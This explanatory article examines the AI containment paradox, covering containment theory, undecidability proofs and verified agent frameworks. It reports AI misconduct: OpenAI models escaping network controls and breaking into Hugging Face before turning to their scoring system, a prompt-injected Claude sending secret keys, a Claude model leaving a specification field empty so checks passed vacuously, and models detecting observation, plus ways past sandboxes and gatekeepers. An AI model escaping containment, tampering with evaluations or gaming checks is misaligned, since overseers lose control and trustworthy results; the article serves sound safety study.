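# The containment problem for advanced AI, and why containing a system can require the capability being contained

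## What containment means and what the paradox claims

In AI safety, containment means limiting an AI system's effects outside a boundary its operators have authorised, whatever the system's aims. The boundary might be one computer, a company's network or a list of permitted websites. Containment includes preventing a system from copying itself to machines its developer does not control. Security engineers have long done something similar with computer viruses and other untrusted code. Unlike a virus, an advanced AI system may be better than its operators at finding flaws in the barrier. This possibility leads to the containment paradox, the claim that containing a capable system can require the same capability that containment was meant to limit.

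For a long time, only philosophers and a few computer scientists studied the problem. That had changed by July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got past controls meant to cut them off from the internet during a security test, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What there is to contain

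An AI model is physically a large file of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted until the model does its task well. The file is stored on servers and does nothing by itself. To run the model, software loads the weights onto specialised chips, feeds in some text and computes a continuation. With a simple chatbot, a person just reads the continuation. With an agent, an ordinary program also searches the model's output for requests in an agreed format, such as to run a command, fetch a web page or change a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This loop can repeat a great many times before anybody looks at what happened.

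What an agent can affect depends on where its commands run and what its operators let those commands access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes three set-ups for the company's Claude models. Code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service runs on Anthropic's servers, in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) whose files last only for the session. Claude Code, a programming agent, works on the user's machine, with access to the user's files and command line. Claude Cowork, which is for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. That code can access only the folders the user picked, and the user's passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine.

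Such arrangements can fail in several ways. An agent with network access can send data or commands to other machines. If it obtains a password, it can do whatever the password's owner is allowed to do. It can also exploit a bug in the sandbox. Someone can steal the weights, or the model can copy them out itself, which is called self-exfiltration. Whoever then holds the copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The agent may also persuade the people who read its output to release it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, cite role-playing experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked the people playing its gatekeepers into releasing it, although they had a financial incentive to refuse.

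### Containment, control and alignment

The same paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a person at most mental work. Babcock and colleagues define containing an AGI as both preventing it from "tampering with its environment without authorization" and keeping what testers observe of it trustworthy.

Neither half assumes that the system is hostile. Their example is an AGI trained only to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run arbitrary code and set the score to the largest number its memory field can hold, 2³¹ − 1. A capable enough system might do the same, detect that the surrounding software could record an even higher number, and break out of the simulated games console to reach it. It would then be running code on a real server, still aiming only for a higher score.

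The half about observations is easy to neglect. Disconnecting a computer from the internet blocks most ways of acting on the world but doesn't protect the test results from tampering. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that in the OpenAI incident, the agents kept coordinating after finding the answers to their test and turned to the system that would score them. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared this to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it.

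Containment is usually placed among other safety methods using the classification in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom divides the ways of controlling a very capable system into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do by giving it acceptable goals. Capability control includes boxing (barriers and narrow communication channels), incentives (an environment in which the system benefits from cooperating), stunting (keeping the system slow or ignorant) and tripwires (checks that shut the system down when it does something forbidden). Containment is roughly boxing plus tripwires. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure.

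Alignment, the effort to make a system's behaviour serve its developers' intended aims, falls on the motivation side. In principle, a fully aligned system would need no container. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, make this point about an AGI that has learned human values and would help its creators find and fix its faults. But they expect developers to get this wrong on the first try, so they want containers during testing and repair. They also treat "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" as synonyms.

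Anthropic's engineers use the word more narrowly, to mean restricting what an agent is able to do. They distinguish this from supervision, in which somebody watches what the agent does and steps in. They prefer containment because users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. But a person who can refuse a command does enforce a limit, though an imperfect one, and Babcock and colleagues count tripwires among the parts of a container. This section therefore uses "guard" for whatever enforces the limit, whether that is a person, an ordinary program or another AI system.

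Containment cannot prevent some kinds of failure. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes cases in which an agent reached systems it should not have reached from a 2026 incident in which an agent handling a gym booking interfered with other people's reservations. The coalition classes the gym incident as a failure of authority. Containment would not have prevented it, because someone had given the agent the access it used. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) adds that methods for detecting a loss of control have fallen behind what the systems can do, and that people cannot contain what they cannot detect.

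Other writers use "containment" more broadly. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, borrows the term from Cold War strategy and uses it to mean limiting the spread of a technology. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) calls an AGI uncontained once it is widely available, whether its developer released it or someone stole it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) counts as containment any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, even human enhancement. Anthropic's safety policy once used "containment risks" for the dangers of merely possessing a powerful model. These senses overlap with the narrow one when a model's weights are stolen, because the model has then both escaped its developer's boundary and spread.

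### Three claims under one name

The phrase "containment paradox" has no agreed originator, and people use it to mean different things. The page for *The Sandboxing Tradeoff in Agent Design*, from the AI-generated podcast My Weird Prompts, uses it for the trade-off between permissions and usefulness: an agent with few permissions is of little use, but every added permission gives an attacker another opening. This difficulty is real, but it is familiar in computer security and not specific to capable systems. The arguments that better deserve the name are mostly older and were made under other titles. They amount to three separate claims.

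The matching claim is that a guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards. The argument is that to stop a harmful action, the guard has to recognise it as harmful, which requires foreseeing its consequences. A more capable system can find actions whose consequences a less capable guard cannot foresee. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave an early version of this argument in 1993. He imagined a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly, and suggested that the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

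Yampolskiy looks for more rigorous support in cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and organisms. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety relates the number of ways a system can be disturbed to the number of responses its regulator has. If there are 100 disturbances, each needing its own response, a regulator with 10 responses cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 100/10 = 10. Roger Conant and Ashby later proved that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. This inference is weaker than it looks, because both results concern a regulator that responds to disturbances as they come, whereas a barrier reduces the number that get through. If a sandbox lets out only a yes or a no, the guard has two cases to deal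 with, however intricate the process behind them.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the matching claim to prediction and call the result a paradox. They argue that intelligence is closely tied to predictive ability, so if a less intelligent system can easily predict what a more intelligent one will do, the second is arguably not so intelligent after all. They grant that safety requires predicting only whether the results will fall within an acceptable set, not every action, but they suspect that even this may be impossible. Others rely on a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will do harm.

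The claim also has an empirical form. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of these products would hold against a smarter-than-human system. The blogger jarbon gives the popular version in *The Zookeeper*, in which capability eventually outpaces containment. Cotra told Axios that securing test environments is by itself a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months. This is a forecast about rates of progress, not a logical barrier, and it assumes that the agents keep the same motivations. Cotra therefore proposes learning how to train models that do not try to cheat.

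The regress claim builds on the matching claim. If only a very capable AI can guard a very capable AI, then the guard is itself dangerous and needs its own guard. Yampolskiy cites the economist Joshua Gans for a "recursive or meta" control problem. If people face a control problem when they switch on an AI more powerful than themselves, so does an AI that switches on a still more powerful one. Security companies have reached the same conclusion through practice. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* holds that defenders will need agents to counter attacks by agents, and that they must also keep their own agents within bounds.

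In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days on OpenAI's premises to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the models' reasoning. They could do this only by relying heavily on AI agents, one of which had taken part in the attack. Cotra said the researchers do not believe this agent deceived them but have no way to confirm that it didn't.

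Still, the regress depends on the claim that a guard must be as capable as the thing it guards. If each guard can be somewhat weaker than the thing it guards, the chain may eventually reach a guard simple enough for people to check by hand. The regress never starts if the original guard is an ordinary program that engineers have already checked.

The testing claim is that a dangerous capability has to exist before anyone can learn how to contain it. Babcock and colleagues write that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves." OpenAI's case fits this closely, since the models broke out while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher goes further and thinks that even safe tests reveal almost nothing new about how models would act unwatched, because models now recognise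 so well when somebody is watching.

A perfectly strong guard would make the test safe, but nobody could know that the guard was strong enough without a system to test it on. Researchers could learn from weaker systems instead, but whether that works depends on how abruptly capability grows. Babcock and colleagues distinguish a soft takeoff, in which capability rises slowly enough for experiments to keep up, from a hard takeoff, in which it rises sharply past some critical point. The testing claim is far more serious in a hard takeoff.

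### How capable the guard must be

All three claims depend on how capable a guard must be to contain a system, though the testing claim adds the problem of finding this out in time. Let c be the system's capability, and let g(c) be the least capability a guard needs to contain it. For each part of containment (predicting the system, testing it, watching it, defending against it and recapturing it), g(c) could behave in three ways as c grows.

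g(c) may be a constant. A cash machine with a daily limit pays a brilliant swindler no more from one account than it pays anybody else. Anthropic has a close counterpart. In February 2026 one of its researchers, in a planned exercise, tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that contained an instruction to send secret keys to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that judge intent had nothing to go on, since the request came from the user. A rule that blocks outgoing traffic stops the transfer regardless, and the rule need not understand anything.

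g(c) may rise with c and yet stay below it. A football referee needs sharper eyes and better legs for professionals than for schoolchildren, and no referee has to play as well as the players. Anthropic's software can inspect what an agent's tools send back before the agent's model reads it, looking for hidden instructions, and its engineers say a small, fast model can do this work. How long a guard of this sort can stay behind as the systems improve is a matter for experiment.

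g(c) may also be equal to or greater than c, which is the matching claim. For example, a guard who could reliably predict a chess grandmaster's next move could also play that move, and so would be as strong a player as the grandmaster.

A system's capability varies by task. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else, and a system may be superb at finding software flaws and mediocre at persuading people. So c has to mean ability at whatever would defeat the particular guard. A low g(c) can also mean a less useful system. Babcock and colleagues rate containers as light, medium or heavy according to how much they hamper the work. One of their heavy containers lets the system answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. They say this limit is effective against a system that might talk its way out, but would severely reduce the system's usefulness.

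## Predicting whether a program will do harm

A guard that could predict which programs would do harm could refuse to run those and allow the rest. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no algorithm can make this prediction correctly for every program. The proof is sound, but its conclusion is much narrower than the one many popular accounts drew, that nobody can build a complex AI system safely. It also gives little support to the claim that a guard must be as capable as the system it guards. A related result about predictions with a time limit comes closer to supporting that claim.

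### The proof

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. They split containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) computes Harm(R, D), blocks the run if the result is TRUE, and allows it otherwise. Control is easy to write given Harm, so containment depends on whether Harm can exist.

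A test for whether a program will do harm has to finish every time and be right every time. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm can do this for every input. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is undecidable. Suppose somebody had a method that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program G that reads the text of any program, uses the method to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text, and does the opposite. If the method's answer is "stops", G loops forever; if the answer is "runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the method predicts. The method is therefore wrong about G, so no method can always give the right answer.

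Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm with a two-line program, HaltHarm(T, I). The first line runs a program T on an input I, in isolation, so that T cannot hurt anybody by itself. The second runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. The computer reaches the second line if T stops, but not if T runs forever, so Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would be TRUE exactly when T stops on I. Anyone who had Harm could therefore solve the halting problem by applying it to HaltHarm. Since no program can solve the halting problem, Harm does not exist.

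*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers greater than 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, and running the program for a million steps without incident would not show that it is harmless.

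Alfonseca and colleagues first bring superintelligence into the argument with Assumption 2. They assume, because R and D are arbitrarily complex, that R can simulate a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program it receives as data), that D includes every input such a machine can take, and that R's programming language contains HarmHumans(). They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

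Alfonseca and colleagues also draw on a more general theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the same wrapping trick, with a program that first runs T on I and then behaves like some program known to have the property. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived, since displaying superintelligence is a property of this kind.

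Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its text. A guard can always check how long a program is or whether it contains the command HarmHumans(). In a language where programs cannot create new basic commands as they run, a program without that command will never execute it.

### Busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate how hard such prediction is in practice. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a fixed number of states, each with rules for what to write, which way to move along the tape and which state to enter next. Among all the machines with n states and two symbols that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks. Tibor Radó showed in 1962 that no algorithm can recognise busy beavers for every n.

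When the paper came out, mathematicians knew the busy beavers only up to four states. The best known five-state machine, which two researchers had found in 1989, left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. The best six-state machine the paper lists runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that no five-state machine that halts runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and the collaboration checked it with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The result was the first new Busy Beaver value in over 40 years.

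People have settled whether every machine in a finite class halts, even though the general problem is undecidable, but the effort must keep growing as the machines get larger. Let S(n) be the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes before it stops. Anyone who knows S(n) can decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the problem may be solvable for a given n, but that the complexity of the algorithm that solves it has to increase without limit as n grows.

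Pérez-Acle proves a similar result about the length of a guard's rules. If a guard with n bits of rules never clears an unsafe program, it also fails to clear some safe program that is only about n bits long. This resembles the matching claim, with length in place of intelligence, but length is a poor substitute. A five-state machine has no intelligence, yet mathematicians needed decades to work out how machines of this class behave. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine, with its vast number of states, would be even harder to inspect. But a long program written to be readable can be far easier to understand than a tiny one that behaves chaotically.

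### What the theorem leaves open

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which distinguishes between predicting all programs and predicting one. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a developer needs to know about the system it has built, not about every possible program. Engineers routinely predict how particular programs will behave, and have even proved that an operating system meets its specification.

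Assumption 2 is meant to close this gap by making R as general as all programs together, but it only describes what R can do, and the proof depends on what R will do. HaltHarm harms people if and only if the program inside it stops, whereas a system that can imitate any computer need not attack people when the imitation ends. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". As CSER replied, people don't carry out arbitrary calculations but choose them for reasons, and an AI system could likewise be one that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

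That last suggestion looks less reassuring now than it did in 2021, since AI agents routinely write and run new programs. Training also produces their neural networks, so no engineer chose each step of the computation or can simply read it off. CSER granted that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk. How well people can predict a particular trained network is therefore an empirical question, which the halting problem does not settle.

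Yampolskiy accepts that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs, and that researchers could in theory design a system with the safety properties they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the same point, contrasting a system people design with a black box from outer space. But Yampolskiy still expects an arbitrary system, and he estimates the odds from conference attendance. A leading machine learning conference draws more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, or 1%. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as others, he estimates a chance of about 9% that they build the first general AI, and about 91% that it is built without safety in mind. Attendance at a workshop is weak evidence about who will build what. A carelessly built system is also still one particular system, which people can study, whereas "arbitrary" in Rice's theorem refers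 to every possible program at once.

A second gap is that the definition of Control requires it to allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) states that, for a property such as "this agent stays within its refund limit", no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound (it never clears a bad one), complete (it clears every good one) and decidable (it always finishes) all at once. A guard can give up completeness, for example by searching for a proof that a program is safe and blocking the program if it finds none within an hour. An ordinary computer can run such a guard, and no harmful program gets past it as long as its rules of proof are correct.

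A checker that blocks every program it cannot clear will also block some harmless ones. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that a person could easily clear some of these. Suppose a checker A may abstain but is never wrong. One can write a program that runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if A's verdict is that the program always stops, and otherwise stops at once. A would be wrong if it gave that verdict, so it doesn't, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning, but A has to abstain. The paper extends the result to other properties of programs, including ones that matter for safety.

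How much the impossibility result matters depends on how often a guard meets programs it cannot judge correctly. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs, and on programs written to refer to the guard, and found that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs are not representative of what AI agents write, and a capable agent might write adversarial ones on purpose. But a guard that blocks every program it has not cleared would refuse those too. Alfonseca and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they allow for approximate solutions with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Their 2016 preprint lacked that passage, and in it they called containment impossible, whereas in the later version they called "total containment" impossible. Even in the later version, they do not mention that a guard's errors can all be refusals of harmless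 programs.

Violations can also be caught by watching a program run. If the rule is never to open the safe, Pérez-Acle notes, an observer who watches for long enough will see every violation that happens, though no amount of watching can show that a program will never break the rule. Rules about secrecy are harder to check. Suppose a program's published output must be the same whichever of two secret memos it has read. Two outputs that agree so far may differ later, and if one stops appearing, an observer cannot tell whether it has ended or is merely slow. No checker can then confirm every leak, let alone identify every program that doesn't leak.

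HarmHumans() is only a placeholder. Real harm usually results from an action that is innocuous in itself, such as sending an email, which may be harmless or ruinous depending on who reads it. A real version of Harm would need a definition of harm and a model of the world, so in this respect the guard's task is harder than in the theorem. But the proof also works for any trivial action. If "send an email" replaces HarmHumans(), the proof shows that no algorithm can predict, for every program, whether it will send an email. An engineer can still prevent any program from sending emails by running it on a computer with no network connection.

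Finally, the proof does not depend on how intelligent the guard or the system is. Any guard that is an algorithm fails at the complete task, however far it surpasses the system, and even when the programs it must judge are as simple as HaltHarm. The theorem therefore does not establish how g(c), the capability a guard needs against a system of capability c, depends on c.

### Predicting a limited number of steps

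Real programs do not run forever, so a guard might check only what a program will do in its first T steps. This question is decidable, since the guard can run the program in isolation for T steps and observe what it does. But a version of the argument about G shows that no general method can answer the question correctly for every program in much less than about T steps. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the classic theorem of this type in 1965.

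Take T = 1,000,000. Suppose a predictor P reads the text of any program and reports, after at most 1,000 steps, whether the program will open the safe during its first million steps. A programmer can then write a program called Contrary:

1. Make a copy of Contrary's own text (a standard trick makes this possible).
2. Run P on that copy.
3. If P's output is "opens the safe", stop. If it is "does not open the safe", open the safe.

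Suppose everything apart from running P takes 5,000 steps. Contrary then finishes by step 6,000, well within the million steps. It has done the opposite of what P predicted, so P is not always right.

More generally, let P take s steps on Contrary and let the rest take k steps. The contradiction arises whenever s + k ≤ T. A predictor that is always right must therefore have s > T − k, which here means more than 995,000 steps. With so slow a predictor the contradiction disappears. When the million steps run out, Contrary has not yet got as far as opening the safe, and "does not open the safe" is the correct answer. (Since k includes the time it takes to copy P's text, the bound only has force if that text is short compared with T.)

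Unlike the undecidability theorem, this result has the form of the matching claim. If we measure a program's capability by the number of steps it may take, roughly as many steps are both necessary and sufficient for a guard that must be right about every program. But needing as many steps does not mean needing as much intelligence. With enough time and computing power, the guard can run the program and watch the safe without understanding what the program does. The guard also cannot run an agent ahead of time in quite this way if the agent will respond to people and websites, because the guard does not yet have those inputs.

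The bound also applies only to the worst case. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes about a million steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the result, 500,000,500,000, almost immediately. If a program's text contains no command that could open the safe, the guard only needs to read the text. Alfonseca and colleagues write that a solution to the harming problem "must simulate the execution" of the program, but that isn't necessary for programs like these. No shortcut that P might take works on Contrary, because Contrary contains P. An AI system with access to its guard's code could deliberately write a program like Contrary, which is a reason to keep the code away from it. A guard that blocks programs it has not cleared by a deadline would still block such a program.

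In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) come close to the regress claim, arguing that checking a finite computer takes a much larger computer, which in turn takes a larger one still, without end. This overstates the memory needed. A computer with M bits of memory and no new input can be in at most 2ᴹ different states, so if it is still running after 2ᴹ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. A checker needs M bits to imitate it and about M more to count the steps, or roughly twice the memory. The main obstacle is time, since with only 300 bits the count could run to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

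They propose building systems that are certain to stop. One pass through an ordinary neural network involves a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so it always finishes, and someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the guarantee of stopping is lost when an outer program runs the network in a loop, as in an agent, and that a limit on the number of steps restores it. Since testing every input is infeasible at any realistic size, they suggest judging each output as it appears and replacing any bad one with a harmless default. They name writing the function that judges the outputs as the main difficulty.

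### Wider claims of impossibility

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy applies the reasoning of the chess grandmaster example to superintelligence and presents it as a proof that nobody can accurately predict such a system's decisions. The argument has some force when the predictor must work unaided and at the system's speed, but it fails when they can run a copy of the system, because they can see what the copy decides without being able to reach that decision themselves. The argument is also about predicting every individual decision, and Yampolskiy concedes that outcomes may still be predictable. Deep Blue's developers could not foresee its moves but correctly expected it to try to win. Similarly, a guard only needs to know whether a move can get past the barrier.

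In his later paper on controllability, Yampolskiy adds the paradox of an AI that follows every order literally and is told "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. He takes this to show that complete control by explicit orders is impossible. The paradox does show that no system or person can carry out every possible order, but containment doesn't depend on that, just as a locked door holds whether or not the person behind it can make sense of a contradictory instruction.

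Yampolskiy also cites results by the physicist David Wolpert, according to which no device can control itself, no two distinguishable devices can control each other, and no infallible general-purpose control apparatus can exist. All of these results are compatible with a guard that controls a system without being controlled by it. Yampolskiy concludes that people can have safer AI but never AI that is 100% safe, and he holds that anything less than 100% is not enough where human extinction is possible. That second claim is a judgement about acceptable risk, and someone could accept all of the mathematics and still reject it.

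Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* presents five limits on complete control of an AI, which she defines as the ability to predict its actions fully and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Two of them, incompleteness and incomputability, rest on the "Disobey" paradox and on Alfonseca and colleagues' proof. Two others concern the system's motives. Indeterminacy means that no set of rules captures human morality, and incorrigibility means that a system able to rewrite itself may stop accepting correction. Both are serious problems for anyone who relies on giving an AI good goals. A barrier that works regardless of the system's goals does not require solving them, but someone still has to decide what it should block.

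Haider bases her remaining limit, unverifiability, on Löb's theorem from mathematical logic. Let S be a formal system capable of arithmetic and A a statement. The theorem is that if S can prove "if A is provable in S, then A is true", then S can prove A. Haider lets A be "this AI is safe" and S the system in which the AI reasons about itself. She argues that if the AI were unsafe, S would still prove A, a contradiction, so no AI can reliably prove its own safety.

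The step to a contradiction doesn't follow. If S proved a false statement, it would be unsound, but it would contradict itself only if it also proved the opposite. Löb's theorem does rule out a consistent system that can prove, for every statement, that its own proofs are trustworthy. In Haider's example, an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and it has to design a more powerful successor. So it cannot prove in general that whatever its successor proves will be true. It might still prove something specific about the successor, such as that its output can only be yes or no, and people outside can look for such a proof with whatever methods they trust.

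Haider recommends much the same approach as people who reject her thesis. She would give up on perfect containment, accept a small error rate, and focus on detecting and limiting dangerous behaviour, using tools such as formal verification and human oversight.

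## Limits that a weaker guard can enforce

A guard that cannot predict a system may still contain it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recommends "dumb" precautions for this reason. A superintelligent system might hack an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it cannot kick down a wall, whether or not anyone knows what it is planning.

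Limits that a weaker guard can enforce provide the strongest case against the containment paradox. If a limit holds whatever the contained system does, the capability a guard needs, g(c), stays constant as the system's capability, c, grows. The usefulness of such limits depends on whether people can build them without mistakes and how much useful work a system can do within them.

### Physical and network isolation

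Some physical limits do not require a clever guard. The Oxford paper's box is a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, buried in a concrete bunker and surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. The system inside has no manipulators and little or no control over anything with moving parts. A cheaper measure is an air gap, which leaves a computer physically unconnected to any network.

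Babcock and colleagues nevertheless consider an air gap insufficient, because they also want a container to keep test results trustworthy. They set six requirements:

- Developers should know every channel through which the system can receive or send information, and the container should close all others.
- The system should have no direct control over log files or debugging output, so that a programmer sees the computation that actually took place.
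- Tripwires should work reliably, and the system should be unable to remove them or inspect them in detail.
- Running the system again on the same inputs should give the same result, so that people can reproduce odd behaviour and study it.
- After a test, operators should be able to restore the hardware to a pristine state.
- Tests that run at the same time or on the same hardware should have no way to communicate with each other.

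An air gap helps mainly with the first of these. Still, most of the list doesn't obviously require a very intelligent guard. An operator can restore a disk from a clean copy without understanding what the system wrote on it. Tripwires are harder because somebody has to decide in advance which behaviour should set them off.

Babcock and colleagues knew of no software in 2016 that met all six requirements. They thought developers could meet them by layering existing tools, so that a system would have to break one layer before it could probe the next, while detectors further out monitored for the attempt. The layers are unlikely to fail independently, because a system skilled enough to find a flaw in one complicated program can probably find one in the next. If each of three layers had a 10% chance of containing a flaw the system could exploit, and those chances were independent, all three would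 fail together in only one case in a thousand, so the actual risk is probably higher.

Sandboxes and virtual machines are complicated programs. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts several incidents from 2026 in which agents got past isolation that ran on ordinary software. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills. The rule "nothing may leave" is as simple for software as for a concrete wall, but the program that enforces it holds only until the system is skilled enough to find a flaw that the builders missed.

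### Proving that a barrier holds

Engineers can try to prove that part of the barrier has no such flaws. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares the idea to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control is lost, whatever the cause. The proof in the paper covers the agent framework, the ordinary program that receives the model's requests and carries them out, but not the AI model itself.

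The framework gives the model an action interface, a fixed set of operations through which it can affect anything outside. A worked example using PocketFlow, a minimal framework, has four kinds of action. Under its policy, the agent may read files only inside one chosen folder, may use only approved tools, and must stop after a set number of steps. If the model requests a file outside the folder, the framework does not carry out the request.

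A tester could try thousands of requests and still miss the one that gets through. Moon and Varshney instead wrote the framework's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs about programs. They replaced the model with a procedure whose code is left unspecified, so the verifier has to allow for it returning any action, in any order. The proof therefore covers both a random number generator and a superintelligence, since either can only return actions from the list.

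Let s be the state of the framework before a step, a the action the AI requests, e the resulting event outside (which may be that nothing happens) and s′ the state afterwards. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true when the step is allowed. The verifier first shows, for a simplified model of the framework, that the policy holds at every step of every possible sequence of actions. It then shows that the detailed program starts in a state matching the simplified model's, and that each step it takes matches a step of the simplified model, with the same action and a corresponding event. So the two stay matched, and the detailed program never takes a step the policy forbids. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its actions, so a more capable AI doesn't add cases to prove unless it has more kinds of action. Dafny needed between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through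 the example programs.

One condition of the guarantee, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the interface. The theorem does not cover flaws in the operating system or the hardware, and they recommend putting a sandbox underneath to deal with those. They also write that their guarantee does not weaken as models improve, because it depends on ordinary code. That is true at the interface, but a more capable system is still better at finding flaws beneath it, and the sandbox meant to stop the system is the kind of software Green and Schneier worry about.

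The running code must also match the formal description. Dafny translates the verified program into Python automatically, but the description leaves out timing and what happens when several processes run at once, so the proof doesn't cover either.

The policy must also express what people wanted, and Moon and Varshney's experiments produced a case where it did not. They had Claude models write the formal specifications from a template. For one program, the template had no field for the sensitive operation that the program performed. When the Claude model could see the program's code, it left the nearest equivalent field empty. The rule that every recorded operation must be permitted was then satisfied automatically, because no operations were recorded. Although the rule restricted nothing, the specification passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

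Even if a policy of this kind is correct, it does not ensure that messages are honest. If the approved tools include email, the proof can guarantee that messages go only to approved addresses, but not that they are safe to read. The choice of interface matters even more, because a general command line can start almost any program. A proof that the agent acts only through the command line therefore rules out very little. Moon and Varshney state that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the framework's designer chose.

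### Checking work the checker could not have done

A guard that refuses every program it cannot prove safe will refuse many if it has to find the proofs itself. It could instead require the system to supply the proofs, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, someone looking for the factors of 8,051 may have to try more than twenty primes, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only one multiplication.

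In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows by fixed logical rules. The kernel applies the same test to a great mathematician's step as to a guess. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), the search for a proof can therefore be as complex and unreliable as anyone likes, provided the kernel accepts the result. Floris van Doorn estimated on a Lean community forum (2025) that the kernel has about 20,000 lines of code, but warned that this might be wrong.

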